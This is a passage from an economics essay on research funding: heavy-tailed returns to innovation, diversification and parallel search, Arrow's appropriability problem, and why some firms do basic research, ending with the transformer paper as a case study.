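The drugs may not be an exception either. Newman puts the statistical error of a good estimate of α at roughly α/√*n*. The estimate for the newer drugs, 1.36, used only 17 cases, so its error is about 0.33, nearly as large as its distance from 1. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because Scherer and colleagues fitted a straight line to a graph, a method that Newman warns can be biased.

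All eight data sets measure what an owner or investor received. A project's payoff to society also includes benefits that other people get without paying, and these could be spread across projects either more evenly than profits or less evenly. The university royalties come closest to basic research, but they cover only inventions that someone licensed, so they would not include Einstein's paper on stimulated emission.

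These samples also leave out many failures. The German patents were valuable enough that their owners paid 16,075 marks in fees to keep them in force until 1995, and the drugs had all reached the market. Including the failures would make the returns look even more concentrated. For example, if companies had abandoned nine candidates for each of the 98 drugs of the 1970s, those 98 would be the top 10% of 980 candidates and would account for all the value.

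### Where the inequality comes from

Frequent failure is not enough to explain these figures; the successes must also differ greatly in size. Scherer and colleagues tested this using success rates that the economist Edwin Mansfield had collected from 16 companies. On average, 57% of projects met their technical aims, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an acceptable return, for an overall success rate of 27%. The researchers then simulated companies whose chances varied around these averages but whose inventions all had the same profit potential. The top 10% took only 24% of the profits, well short of 48%.

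Large differences can arise when many chance events multiply. In another simulation, 100 imaginary companies each began with $1,000, and their values changed randomly every month by amounts typical of new technology shares. The top ten held 31% of the total value after two years and 67% after ten. The final figure for the real listed companies was similar, at 62%. No company in the simulation had better prospects than any other, so an outstanding result can occur without anyone having chosen especially well.

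A process of this kind leads to a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the payoff follows the ordinary bell curve. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a Pareto distribution is a straight line and a lognormal one bends downwards, as most of the innovation data do. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, 1997) found that the lognormal fitted the values of German patents better than the Pareto did. *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer, 1996) reached a similar conclusion about royalties, drugs and start-ups.

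### Why the far tail matters

The choice between the two distributions may sound like a technicality. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, argues that it makes little practical difference when the spread is wide, because a wide lognormal behaves much like a Pareto distribution. That is a reasonable view of the middle of the range, but the two come apart among the very largest payoffs. Suppose that the top 10% hold 62% of the total, as they did among the start-ups, and compare a Pareto and a lognormal distribution that both have this share and the same average:

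| Size of payoff | Chance, Pareto | Chance, lognormal | Share of expected total, Pareto | Share of expected total, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 times the average | 1 in 133 | 1 in 81 | 36% | 26% |
| Over 100 times | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 9,100 | 20% | 1.8% |
| Over 1,000 times | 1 in 44,000 | 1 in 7.5 million | 11% | 0.02% |

A funder can ignore payoffs of more than 1,000 times the average if payoffs follow the lognormal distribution. Under the Pareto distribution, these payoffs account for a ninth of the total value, but a funder would have to support tens of thousands of projects to expect even one.

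A sample of 670 start-ups can hardly show whether payoffs follow a Pareto or a lognormal distribution. It should contain about five investments worth over ten times the average under the Pareto and eight under the lognormal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Above 100 times the average, where the two distributions begin to diverge, the expected number is less than one under both.

Other statisticians have looked at the tail separately from the rest of the distribution. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, found that their data on inventions looked lognormal overall but had a heavier tail than a lognormal distribution would, with α around 0.7 for financial returns. Sornette (2007), in *Nurturing Breakthroughs*, calls the question "a delicate statistical problem". He put α for new drugs at about two-thirds, while Scherer and colleagues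 got 1.22 and 1.36 from the same source. The average drug profit is finite only if α is above 1, as it is in their estimates but not in his.

Returns on inventions seem to be very unequal, and a lognormal distribution seems to describe most of them well. Nobody knows how heavy the far tail is, and there are no comparable data for basic research.

### Averages that depend on one success

The listed technology companies show how much a single case can change an average. Scherer and colleagues calculated that an investor who set aside $1,000 for each of 110 companies would have had $534,580 by the end of 1995. The same money in a NASDAQ index would have grown to $501,908. The new companies did 6.5% better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

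Three of the companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, accounted for $207,675 of the total. Investments in the other 107 would have been worth about a third less than the same investment in the index. The researchers had also missed Microsoft in their first search, and $1,000 set aside for it would have become $129,958. Adding it raises the advantage over the index from 6.5% to about 31%. An analyst could therefore conclude that these companies were a poor, ordinary or excellent investment, depending on how many of these four, out of 111, were included.

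This case also shows that a heavy tail does not guarantee a good return. The winners had very large returns, but the 110 companies together did little better than the market.

The average payoff sometimes depends on values that nobody has measured. The owners of the German patents placed each patent in a value range, and the top range was "above 50" million marks. Gambardella (2023), in *Private and social functions of patents*, calculates an average of 4.4 million marks by counting each patent in that range as 75 million. He also reports that the five patents in it held 54% of the total value. At 75 million each they would hold only about 11%, so the 54% must be based on much higher values, and the sample did include one patent worth around a billion marks. If the five did hold 54%, and the other 767 patents are counted at the same values as before, the average was closer to 8.5 million.

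Larger samples help, but slowly. For payoffs that follow a bell curve, averaging 100 of them cuts the typical error to 10% of what it would be with one. Taleb's figures for the Pareto distribution imply that the error falls only to about 29% if α is 1.5 and 42% if α is 1.25. Scherer and Harhoff therefore warn that a funder still faces considerable risk even after spreading its money across a large number of projects.

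### What the typical project reveals

A reviewer who doesn't want a few very large payoffs to distort the assessment might look at the median project, the middle one when all are ranked by payoff. The median is much more stable than the mean, but it doesn't reflect the size of the largest payoffs, which make up much of the total value. Suppose two research programmes have the same smallest payoff *m*, but α is 1.47 in one and 1.03 in the other, the values that match the shares of 48% and 93%. Their medians are similar, at 1.6*m* and 2.0*m*, but their means are 3.1*m* and 32*m*. The second programme is worth about ten times as much per project, though someone who inspected a few typical projects from each would probably not notice the difference.

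Surveys of patents find a similar gap. Gambardella describes a survey of 8,217 European patents, whose estimated median value was about €400,000 and mean about €3.1 million. The estimates rely on inventors' opinions and assume a lognormal distribution, so the mean is especially doubtful.

Scherer and Harhoff conclude that nobody should condemn a technology programme because many of its projects fail, and that evaluators should concentrate on the few big successes. This is good advice, but a bad programme will also have many failures. Suppose that one project in 100 is a great success in a good programme, and one in 200 in a mediocre one. After 100 projects, the good programme has a 37% chance of having had no great successes, and the mediocre one has a 61% chance. Having no great successes is therefore only weak evidence against a programme, but its managers can't cite the rarity of great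 successes as evidence that it is a good one.

Citations are more evenly distributed than monetary value. For the NIH grants that Li and Agha studied, the mean number of citations was two and a half times the median, compared with nearly eight times for the value of the European patents. Silverberg and Verspagen also found that citations have thinner tails than monetary value, with α between 3 and 5 for citations to patents. If a whole distribution were Pareto with α at 3, the top 10% would hold only 22% of the total. An agency that judges its grants by citations will probably underestimate how much of their total value comes from a few grants.

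### Films as a stand-in for research

In *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber tried to work out what a heavy tail would mean for a country's research budget. They had no good data on the payoffs of research, so they used the box-office revenues of films, which also depend on talent, money and luck. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* took more than $868 million, the second-ranked film $349 million, and the hundredth about $23 million. These revenues fitted a Pareto distribution with α of about 1.3, and α was around 1.5 for other years since 1977.

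They then imagined a country that spends 1% of its national income on research every year. In one version of their model, each year's research returns

½ × *v* × the money spent

where *v* is a random number from a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α of 1.3. The average of *v* is 1.3/0.3, or about 4.3, so on average the country gets back more than twice what it spends. But it loses money whenever *v* is below 2, and the chance of that is 1 − 2^(−1.3), or 59%. If research is less productive and the ½ becomes ⅓, it still returns 1.4 times its cost on average, yet it loses money in 76% of years. When Sornette and Zajdenweber simulated 10,000 years of this second version, they found long periods in which research seemed to be making the country poorer.

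They concluded that any assessment covering only a few major discoveries is bound to be unreliable. They also criticised a 1993 US law that required agencies to measure their results against goals set in advance. They argued that such goals suit ordinary projects but leave no room for the unpredictable discoveries that may supply most of the value.

The mathematics is sound, but there is little evidence that it applies to research. Films earn most of their cinema revenue within a year and their owners collect it, whereas the benefits of electricity took decades to arrive and went to almost everyone. The model also exaggerates year-to-year swings because it treats a year's research as a single draw from the distribution. A large country makes many discoveries in a year, and their total is steadier than any one of them. With α at 1.3, the typical relative error in the total of 1,000 discoveries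 is roughly a fifth of that for one. The warning is more convincing for a small agency or a single field, which may go many years without a major discovery.

### Large harms

All these distributions start at zero or a little above because of what the researchers measured. A royalty cannot be negative, and a shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares. The figures include harm to other people only if the owner has to pay for it, so the data cannot show whether research also produces rare, very large losses.

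In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that uranium hit by neutrons had produced barium, a much lighter element. Physicists soon realised that the uranium nucleus had split. The discovery led to the bombs that killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than seven years later, and also to nuclear power stations. It is hard to say even whether its total payoff is positive or negative, because nobody knows how much harm a future nuclear war might do or how many wars the weapons have prevented.

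A long record of benefits would not rule out such harms. Suppose a typical project produces a benefit of 1 unit, but one in 10,000 causes a disaster costing 20,000 units. The expected payoff per project is about 1 − 2, or −1, so society would be better off without the research. Yet someone who examined 1,000 projects would have a 90% chance of finding no disaster, and in that case would report that the research was worth 1 unit per project.

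The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a gap in the usual argument. If a short record undercounts the great successes, it may undercount the great disasters too. Sornette groups discoveries with catastrophes as extreme events that people have observed too rarely to understand well, though he does not discuss harm from research itself. One can reply that society keeps the useful results of research and discards many of the harmful ones, as governments did when they phased out the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. This probably makes the tail of harms lighter than the tail of benefits. The reply is weakest for weapons, which governments may want to keep because of the harm they can do.

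## Why spread money over many projects

If a few projects provide most of the value and nobody can reliably pick them out in advance, it seems natural to fund many projects. A funder might want a steadier total payoff, a better chance that at least one project succeeds, or a way to learn which lines of research deserve more money. The common comparison to an investor's portfolio blurs these three reasons. Abernathy and Rosenbloom made similar distinctions in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969), where managers who keep rival approaches to one aim going may want better information, the freedom to choose later, or protection in case one approach turns out badly.

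Spreading money over many projects does not by itself raise the expected total return. Suppose a funder has $10 million and ten proposals, each of which returns $3 on average for every dollar spent. The expected total is $30 million whether the funder backs one proposal or all ten. If one proposal averages $4 and the other nine average $3, backing only the best gives an expected $40 million, while an equal split gives $31 million. These totals are the same even if the projects tend to succeed or fail together, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

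The calculation assumes that the tenth million spent on a proposal does as much good as the first. It often does less, and in that case splitting the money does raise the expected total. This gain doesn't depend on uncertainty, since a funder who could foresee every result would split the money for the same reason.

### A better chance of at least one success

If *n* independent projects each succeed with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

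chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each project has a 1% chance of success, funding 100 gives a 63% chance of at least one success, and funding 299 gives a 95% chance. If reviewers can find projects with a 2% chance, 149 are enough for the same 95% chance, so even a modest ability to recognise good proposals can halve the budget needed.

The first 100 projects raise the chance of success from nothing to 63%, the next 100 add 23 percentage points, and the 100 after that add 8 or 9. When society needs only one success, an extra project matters only if all the others fail. A funder who has to choose all the projects at the start, and has already chosen *n*, should add another if

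*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ × *V* > *c*

where *V* is the value of a success and *c* is the cost of a project. With a 1% chance each, the funder should stop at 69 projects if a success is worth 200 times the cost of a project, and at 230 if it is worth 1,000 times the cost. If a success is worth less than 100 times the cost, the funder should not start.

These figures are correct only if the projects are independent. Suppose instead that they all rest on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. Each project has a 2% chance of success if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false, so each still has a 1% chance overall. Then 100 projects give only a 43% chance of at least one success, and adding more projects can't raise that chance above 50%.

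If exactly one of two rival assumptions is true, a funder who supports 150 projects based on each has a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with just under 50% for a funder who supports 300 projects based on the same assumption. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, note that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, which nobody can identify beforehand. In such a case, the failure of one approach makes the success of another more likely. The variety of projects therefore matters as well as their number.

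### When only the best result counts

Imagine two sets of ten projects. In the safe set, every project is certain to yield 10. In the risky set, each project has an independent 10% chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields nothing. Both sets have an expected total of 100. But if the projects are ten designs for the same machine, and people will use only the best one, the safe set is worth 10 and the risky set is worth

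100 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 65

Risk helps here because people can use a good design and ignore the bad ones. This advantage disappears if the risky projects all succeed or fail together, since the set is then worth 10 on average.

Most of a national science budget goes to projects with different aims. A treatment for malaria does not make a treatment for diabetes useless, so the value of having both is closer to the sum of their separate values. When values add up this way, the safe and risky sets of projects are equally good on average. The calculation therefore supports choosing risky projects when they are competing approaches to the same aim, but it does not show that public funders should prefer them in general.

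*Parallel search* means trying several approaches to one aim at once and using the best result. Scherer (2011) gives well-known examples in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. In 1934 the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds of one type and chose five for further experiments, which eventually led to nylon. During the Second World War, the US government initially supported five ways of producing the material for an atomic bomb, although it expected each to cost about $100 million. Experts changed their ranking of the methods several times between 1940 and 1943. In November 1942 the government cancelled the plant for one method, the centrifuge, but poorer countries later came to prefer it.

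Like other success stories, these cannot show how often parallel search is worth the money.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson, whose 1959 article helped found the economics of basic research, also studied parallel search at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. His paper *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development* (1961) includes an example about developing a fighter aircraft, which Scherer goes through in detail.

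The Air Force has several designs that look equally promising. Building and testing a prototype of one costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 0.4 probability of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force will finish only one aircraft, and will choose a good design if it has found one.

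With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is

10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90

With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected cost is

20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an expected $12 million later, because it makes the Air Force less likely to have to finish a poor design. It also saves about seven months. A third saves only another $7.2 million, less than it costs, but may still be worth building if delay is expensive. The last column of the table follows Nelson in counting each month as a $1 million cost.

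| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one at a time | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

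Scherer's first criticism is that Nelson did not consider the plan in the bottom row, in which the Air Force tests one prototype and builds another only if the first turns out to be poor. With up to three prototypes, this is the cheapest plan in the table but also the slowest. It is better than building three at once if a month's delay costs less than about $540,000. Scherer's second criticism is that Nelson simply assumed a cost of delay. The real cost is the benefit that people miss while they wait, so the more valuable the result, the stronger the case for trying several approaches at once.

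Scherer also combined the two methods. He imagined experiments that cost $1,000 each and have a 1% chance of success, where a success brings in $25,000 a year until the 25th year. With future money discounted at 6% a year, the most profitable plan that runs all the experiments in the first year has 108 experiments and a 66% chance of success. A plan spread over two years has 174 experiments and an 83% chance of success, and the experimenter can cancel the second half if the first succeeds. Two rounds were substantially more profitable than one, but a third or fourth added little. In earlier work, he had found that it is cheaper to start small and expand. When each experiment had a 5% chance of success and the target was a 95% chance overall, the best plan had successive rounds of 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 experiments.

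These savings depend on learning something early and cheaply. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought the case for parallel search was clearest when the technical advance was large, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. *Dynamic R&D Investment Policies* (1999) similarly concludes that a company can benefit from developing several projects for a while, even if it will use only one, and then concentrating on the leading project.

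Basic research meets these conditions only in part. An experiment can show within months that an approach does not work, but nobody in 1917 could have run a cheap test to find out how stimulated emission would be used. A funder can therefore tell which lines of research are making scientific progress long before it can tell which will be useful.

### Which project to try first

A funder who tries one approach at a time has to choose an order. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves this problem, assuming that the searcher knows each option's cost, duration and probabilities, that the options are independent, and that only the best result counts. It describes the options as closed boxes, each with a fee for opening it.

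Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation price*. This is the value of the prize already in hand at which it would make no difference whether one opened that box or stopped. The searcher should open the box with the highest reservation price, and stop once the best prize found exceeds the reservation prices of all the boxes still closed. If a box costs *c* to open and contains a prize *R* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, then, ignoring delays, its reservation price is

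*z* = *R* − *c*/*p*

For example, suppose that two projects each cost 20. The safer one has a 50% chance of yielding 100, and the long shot has a 10% chance of yielding 500. Each has an expected net gain of 30, but their reservation prices are 60 and 300, so the funder should try the long shot first. If it succeeds, the funder doesn't need to pay for the safer project. A funder who starts with the safer project will always pay for both, because the long shot is worth trying even after a success. The expected gain is 57 with the long shot first and 55 with the safer project first.

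A project with a lower expected value can still be the best one to try first. In Weitzman's example, one technology costs less, takes half as long, and has an expected net value of 55.5, compared with 19.7 for a second technology. The best plan starts with the second, because it has a 20% chance of a very large saving. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains that the riskier choice gives the searcher more information about what to do next. But in Weitzman's example, starting with the riskier technology raises the expected value of the plan only slightly, from 55.9 to 56.3. If the funder could afford only one technology, it should choose the one with the higher expected value.

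Weitzman acknowledged that his model leaves out parallel search, projects that a funder can abandon halfway, and options whose results are related. He thought it plausible that a searcher should start with an option whose result reveals something about the others, but he had no simple rule for this. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, later extended the method to searchers who learn about their options as they search, and found that reservation prices still give the best search order for many ways of learning.

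The method is useful for choosing among known ways to reach a known goal. It is hard to apply to the eventual uses of basic research, because nobody can calculate a reservation price under deep uncertainty.

### Why rivals choose similar approaches

Dasgupta and Maskin doubted that competition between researchers would produce enough variety without planning. They modeled two firms that each choose a project from a range of possibilities. Similar projects tend to succeed or fail together, and unusual ones cost more. Society uses only the better of the two results, and the firm that achieved it collects the whole value. In this model, the firms choose projects that are more alike than would be best for society.

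A simplified example illustrates the problem. Two laboratories compete for a prize of 100, which they share if both succeed. The standard approach has a 30% chance of working and an unusual one has an independent 15% chance. If both laboratories take the standard approach, they succeed or fail together, so society has a 30% chance of a solution and each laboratory expects 15. If one of them switches, society's chance rises to

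1 − 0.7 × 0.85 = 40.5%

But the laboratory that switches can now expect only

0.15 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50) = 12.75

It therefore has no reason to switch. Much of the benefit would go to its rival, whose expected prize would rise from 15 to 27.75 because it would seldom have to share.

Dasgupta and Maskin thought that academics, who compete to be first, have the same problem, and concluded that "they work on projects which are far too similar". They called this conclusion tentative, and it came from a theory with two competitors rather than from data on academics. They also found that competition can make firms spend too much on winning, so they could not determine whether firms do too much research overall. Tandon, in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, similarly argues that some duplication is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but that competing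 firms may duplicate too much.

If Dasgupta and Maskin are right, a public funder can do some good by paying for approaches that others neglect. It would do much less good by awarding even a large number of grants for the same approach.

### How steady a large portfolio is

Scherer and Harhoff warn that some risk remains even in a large portfolio. It remains because the average payoff becomes steady only slowly as projects are added. If payoffs are independent and have a finite standard deviation *s*, the standard deviation of the average of *n* payoffs is *s*/√*n*. Halving this standard deviation therefore takes four times as many projects.

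If payoffs follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent α between 1 and 2, the standard deviation is infinite and a different rule applies. The largest payoff is then typically about as big as the error in the total, so both grow in proportion to *n*^(1/α). Dividing by *n* gives the typical error of the average, which shrinks in proportion to

1 / *n*^(1 − 1/α)

If α is 1.5, the exponent is one-third, and halving the error takes eight (2³) times as many projects. It takes about 20 times as many if α is 1.3, the value Sornette and Zajdenweber found for films, and about 2,000 times as many if α is 1.1. These figures apply to portfolios that are already large, and smaller ones become steady even more slowly.

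The lognormal distribution, which Scherer found fits most data on innovation better than the Pareto, has a finite standard deviation. Quadrupling the number of independent projects therefore halves the standard deviation of their average, but it is very large when there are few projects. Suppose a funder wants it to be no more than 10% of the expected value. This takes about 1,100 projects if the top 10% hold 62% of the total, as in one sample of start-ups, and nearly 18,000 if they hold 84%, as with Harvard's patent royalties.

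In later simulations, Scherer drew 40 sets of 100 payoffs from the same lognormal distribution. The largest payoff in a set ranged from $58,010 to $1,065,124. Even with 100 projects each, two agencies with equally good judgment could therefore have very different records because of luck.

If α is 1 or less, as Scherer and colleagues estimated for most of their samples, the average does not become steady. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports that spreading such risks makes the average larger or more variable, the opposite of the usual effect. For example, if α is 1 and the smallest payoff is $1 million, one project has a 10% chance of yielding more than $10 million, but the average of two independent projects has an 11.5% chance of exceeding that amount. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes a general result of this kind, that the average of several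 projects is at least as likely as a single project to exceed any given amount. This is good for a research funder, though bad for an insurer, whose large outcomes are losses. But it is only a mild argument for spreading money, because real payoffs have a ceiling. The average of two projects then has the same expected value as one project, so it must be less likely to exceed some amounts.

Steady returns matter most to a borrower who owes a fixed sum. *Towards a Framework for a New Research Ecosystem* (Savona, Alberini and colleagues, 2023) describes funds that would pool many candidate drugs and borrow money against them. Suppose a fund holds 100 independent candidates, each with a 5% chance of success, and needs at least two successes to repay its lenders. It has a 96% chance of repaying them, which might satisfy investors who would never lend to a single project.

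Savona and colleagues add that this method is poorly suited to Alzheimer's disease, because failure is extremely likely and there are too few different kinds of project to combine. They suggest that a government agency may have to fund such research. A government can also spread its losses over millions of taxpayers, so it has less need for a steady total than a private fund.

### When to concentrate

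Some projects are useless below a certain size. Two half-built particle colliders would not have found the Higgs boson. Others have high fixed costs. If every project needs $1 million of equipment before research can begin, a $100 million budget leaves $80 million for research with 20 projects but only $20 million with 80. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that pursuing only one project is best when large projects are sufficiently more efficient than small ones.

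Ericson (2020) argues in *Picking Winners* that a government should sometimes support a few technologies even if it has no special knowledge of which are best. Ericson quotes Rosenberg's contrary advice to maintain a "deliberately diversified research portfolio". In Ericson's model, scientists are scarce and each new product takes some customers from similar ones. A firm ignores its rivals' losses when deciding whether to develop a product, so firms develop too many products, with too few scientists working on each.

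This is compatible with the finding that rivals' projects are too similar, because Dasgupta and Maskin kept the number of projects fixed, while Ericson let it vary. Competing firms could both start too many projects and make them too similar. Ericson's argument is plausible for close substitutes, such as different ways of generating clean electricity. It applies less to basic research in unrelated fields, where one discovery seldom makes another redundant.

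A funder may also have good reason to think that one line of research is better than another. In the earlier example, exactly one of two rival assumptions is true, and each project based on the true one has a 2% chance of success. If the funder is 60% confident in one assumption, it should base 160 of 300 projects on that assumption and 140 on the other to maximise the chance of at least one success. Even if it is 90% confident, it should still base 96 projects on the other assumption. This gives a 97% chance of at least one success, compared with 90% if all 300 projects were based on the favoured assumption.

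A smaller funder who is 90% confident in its favourite theory and can afford only 100 projects should base all of them on that theory, which gives a 78% chance of success. Dividing them in the same proportion as the larger funder would reduce that chance to 72%. A small foundation may therefore be right to back only its favourite theory, while a national agency with the same beliefs should also pay for work on the rival one.

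## Why the state should pay and not only firms

Venture investors back many start-ups in the hope that a few will do extremely well. Drug companies pay for work on many compounds that never reach a patient. Both accept unpredictable and very unequal payoffs without asking taxpayers to cover their losses, so the case for public funding can't rest on such payoffs alone.

A venture investor owns shares in the companies that succeed, and a drug company holds patents on the drugs that work, so profits from the successes can pay for the failures. Economists call the share of a discovery's value that its funder can capture *appropriability*. Benefits to people who did not pay for the research are *spillovers*. If appropriability is low, a firm can fund a hundred projects, make a very valuable discovery and still lose money.

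### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Any number of people can use a theorem without using it up. Arrow argued in 1962 that private enterprise underinvests in research because of this feature of knowledge and two others. He called the three indivisibility, inappropriability and uncertainty.

He used "indivisibility" to mean that finding something out costs the same whether one person uses the result or a million do. Letting one more person use it costs almost nothing, so society gains most if the knowledge is free. But then the discoverer earns nothing from it. If a firm charges for the knowledge, the price will put off some people who could have used it, and the more successfully the firm charges, the less other people will use what it knows.

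Inappropriability means that the discoverer can't charge everyone who benefits. Arrow imagined somebody finding, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. The tests benefit everyone who uses the metal for that reason, another inventor who decides to test chemically related metals, and that inventor's customers. A patent system that collected from all of them would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle". The problem is worst for basic research, because its results are used mainly in further research.

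Uncertainty matters because researchers cannot insure against failure the way homeowners insure against fire. An insurer who paid out whenever a project failed would weaken the researchers' incentive to succeed, and would struggle to tell bad luck from lack of effort. Arrow thought a large corporation with many small projects could insure itself, though imperfectly.

Selling a discovery to someone better placed to use it is also difficult. As Arrow put it, "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has it without paying. A buyer might instead offer the average value of past discoveries of the same kind. But if a few discoveries are worth far more than the rest, the owner of one of those few would be offered far less than it is worth. A patent helps because the seller can describe the discovery without losing control of it, but patent law generally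 excludes laws of nature.

Even an inventor with a perfect patent may capture less of a great advance than of a small one. Suppose that people buy 100 − *p* units of a product when the price is *p* dollars, and that competing firms make it for $60 a unit. They sell 40 units at $60. An inventor then offers them a cheaper method in return for a royalty on each unit:

| | Cost falls to $50 | Cost falls to $10 |
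|---|---|---|
| **Most profitable royalty** | $10 | $45 |
| **Price to buyers** | $60 | $55 |
| **Inventor's income** | $400 | $2,025 |
| **Gain to society if the method were free** | $450 | $3,250 |
| **Share the inventor captures** | 89% | 62% |

After the small improvement, the inventor takes the whole saving on all 40 units. After the large one, the inventor earns the most by lowering the price a little, which benefits buyers, but many people who would have bought at $10 still go without. Arrow tentatively inferred a bias against major inventions, which would be serious if they account for most of the value of research.

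### When nobody knows which industry will benefit

Richard Nelson's 1959 article links a firm's ability to profit from basic research to the unpredictability of the results. A firm that makes only one kind of product can profit from a discovery about that product, but the results of basic research may be useful in a quite different industry. Nelson therefore expected firms with many product lines to support more of it. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes his passage saying that a broad firm can expect to benefit "whatever direction the path of research may take". One of his cases was DuPont's nylon, which grew out of work on polymers that Wallace Carothers began with no practical objective. The company thought that almost any breakthrough in that field would be worth something to it.

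Imagine a study that costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, the result is worth $100 million to society, so the expected payoff is $20 million and the study is worth funding. A firm in the industry that uses the result can capture 60% of its value. If everybody knows which industry that will be, a firm there expects

0.2 × 0.6 × $100 million = $12 million

and pays for the study. Now suppose the use is equally likely to turn up in any of ten industries. A firm in one of them expects only $1.2 million, and would have to operate in nine of the ten before the study became profitable. The study, its chance of success and its value to society are all the same as before. The firm declines only because nobody can foresee the use.

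Funding more studies does not help the firm, because a larger portfolio makes its loss more certain. If it spent $1 billion on 100 studies, it could expect $120 million back, while society as a whole would gain $2 billion.

Firms from all ten industries could share the cost, as Nelson recognised when he discussed cooperative laboratories. Each would pay $1 million and expect $1.2 million back. But a firm that stayed out would save its $1 million and could still read the results if the others published them. If the others kept the results secret, fewer people could find uses for them.

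Akcigit and colleagues tested Nelson's idea with data on French firms from 2000 to 2006 and found that firms active in more industries devoted a larger share of their research to basic work. They then fitted a model of the whole economy to the data and estimated that firms fail to capture 68% of the benefits that basic research brings across industries. The 68% figure depends on the model, which in its main version assumes that applied research benefits only the industry it targets. The link between breadth and basic research is firmer evidence for Nelson's idea, although firms that differ in breadth may also differ in other ways.

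Firms can also do too much research. Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, a survey of the economics of the subject, give two reasons. Firms racing to be first ignore how their spending lowers their rivals' chances. And a new heart drug that is only slightly better than the old one might take nearly the whole market, so its maker earns far more than the improvement is worth. Bryan and Williams still judge that society gains much more from research than the firms that pay for it do. A firm also needs a product to take a rival's customers, so the second reason mainly concerns applied research and development.

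### Why some firms do basic research anyway

In the 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of AT&T's Bell Labs discovered faint radiation left over from the early universe, which won them a Nobel Prize. AT&T was interested in astrophysics because it wanted to send telephone calls by microwave and satellite. According to AcaWiki's summary of the 1990 article *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, Nathan Rosenberg found that firms often reach basic results by accident while working on something practical. Established firms that plan far ahead can also treat basic research as a long-term investment, and some use it to impress government buyers.

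Another of Rosenberg's reasons is that a firm may need to do research to keep up with what other people discover. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal had developed this idea in 1989, arguing that a firm's own research helps it to recognise, understand and use outside findings, an ability they called *absorptive capacity*. On this account, a discovery that anyone may read is useful only to people with the training to understand it. This weakens the idea that knowledge flows effortlessly to everybody, but it also means that university research gives firms a reason to do their own, since without outside research they would have less to absorb.

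Ceccagnoli, Lee and Walsh (2023), in *Reaching beyond low-hanging fruit*, looked for both effects in a survey of more than 5,100 American manufacturers, to see whether firms that did basic research launched products further from existing practice. For products invented in-house, this was true only of firms operating in several industries, as Nelson would have predicted. For products based on inventions bought or licensed from outside, it was true whether or not the firm was diversified, which suggests that in-house scientists helped it choose well. The survey cannot show that basic research caused the difference, since adventurous firms might be more likely both to do basic research and to launch novel products.

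Some firms therefore do profit from basic research, but this depends on unusual breadth, a long time horizon or a need to follow outside science. Private basic research may also be in decline. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi conclude that large firms still value patents but no longer value the scientific capability that produces them. Many now rely on universities and start-ups instead.

A monopoly would get more of the benefit of its research than a firm with competitors, and AT&T was nearly a monopoly. But Arrow pointed out that a monopolist has less reason than an outside inventor to replace a product that already earns it a profit. In the example with the royalties, a monopolist making the product for $60 would already earn $400. Cutting the cost to $10 would raise its profit to $2,025, a gain of $1,625, whereas an outside inventor would gain the full $2,025.

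### The transformer

In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described a new design for neural networks called the transformer. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at the same time, and for each word it gives more weight to those that help interpret it. This suited chips that do many calculations at once, so developers could train much larger networks on much more text.

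Google published the design and released code. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in 2018 and for ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic and many other companies also built products on it. By 2023 all eight authors had left Google, several of them to start companies. This fits Arrow's account, in which knowledge spreads partly through staff moving between firms. Google obtained a patent in 2019, but its rivals kept building language models. Google had also benefited from outside research, since the design relies on the attention mechanism, which researchers at the University of Montreal introduced in 2014.

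Other people benefited from the transformer research that Google paid for, but so did Google, which used transformers in its search engine, translation service and chatbots. The largest model in the original transformer paper took eight chips three and a half days to train. Even with salaries and failed experiments included, the company has almost certainly recovered what the work cost. A firm can therefore capture a small share of an enormous value and still profit.

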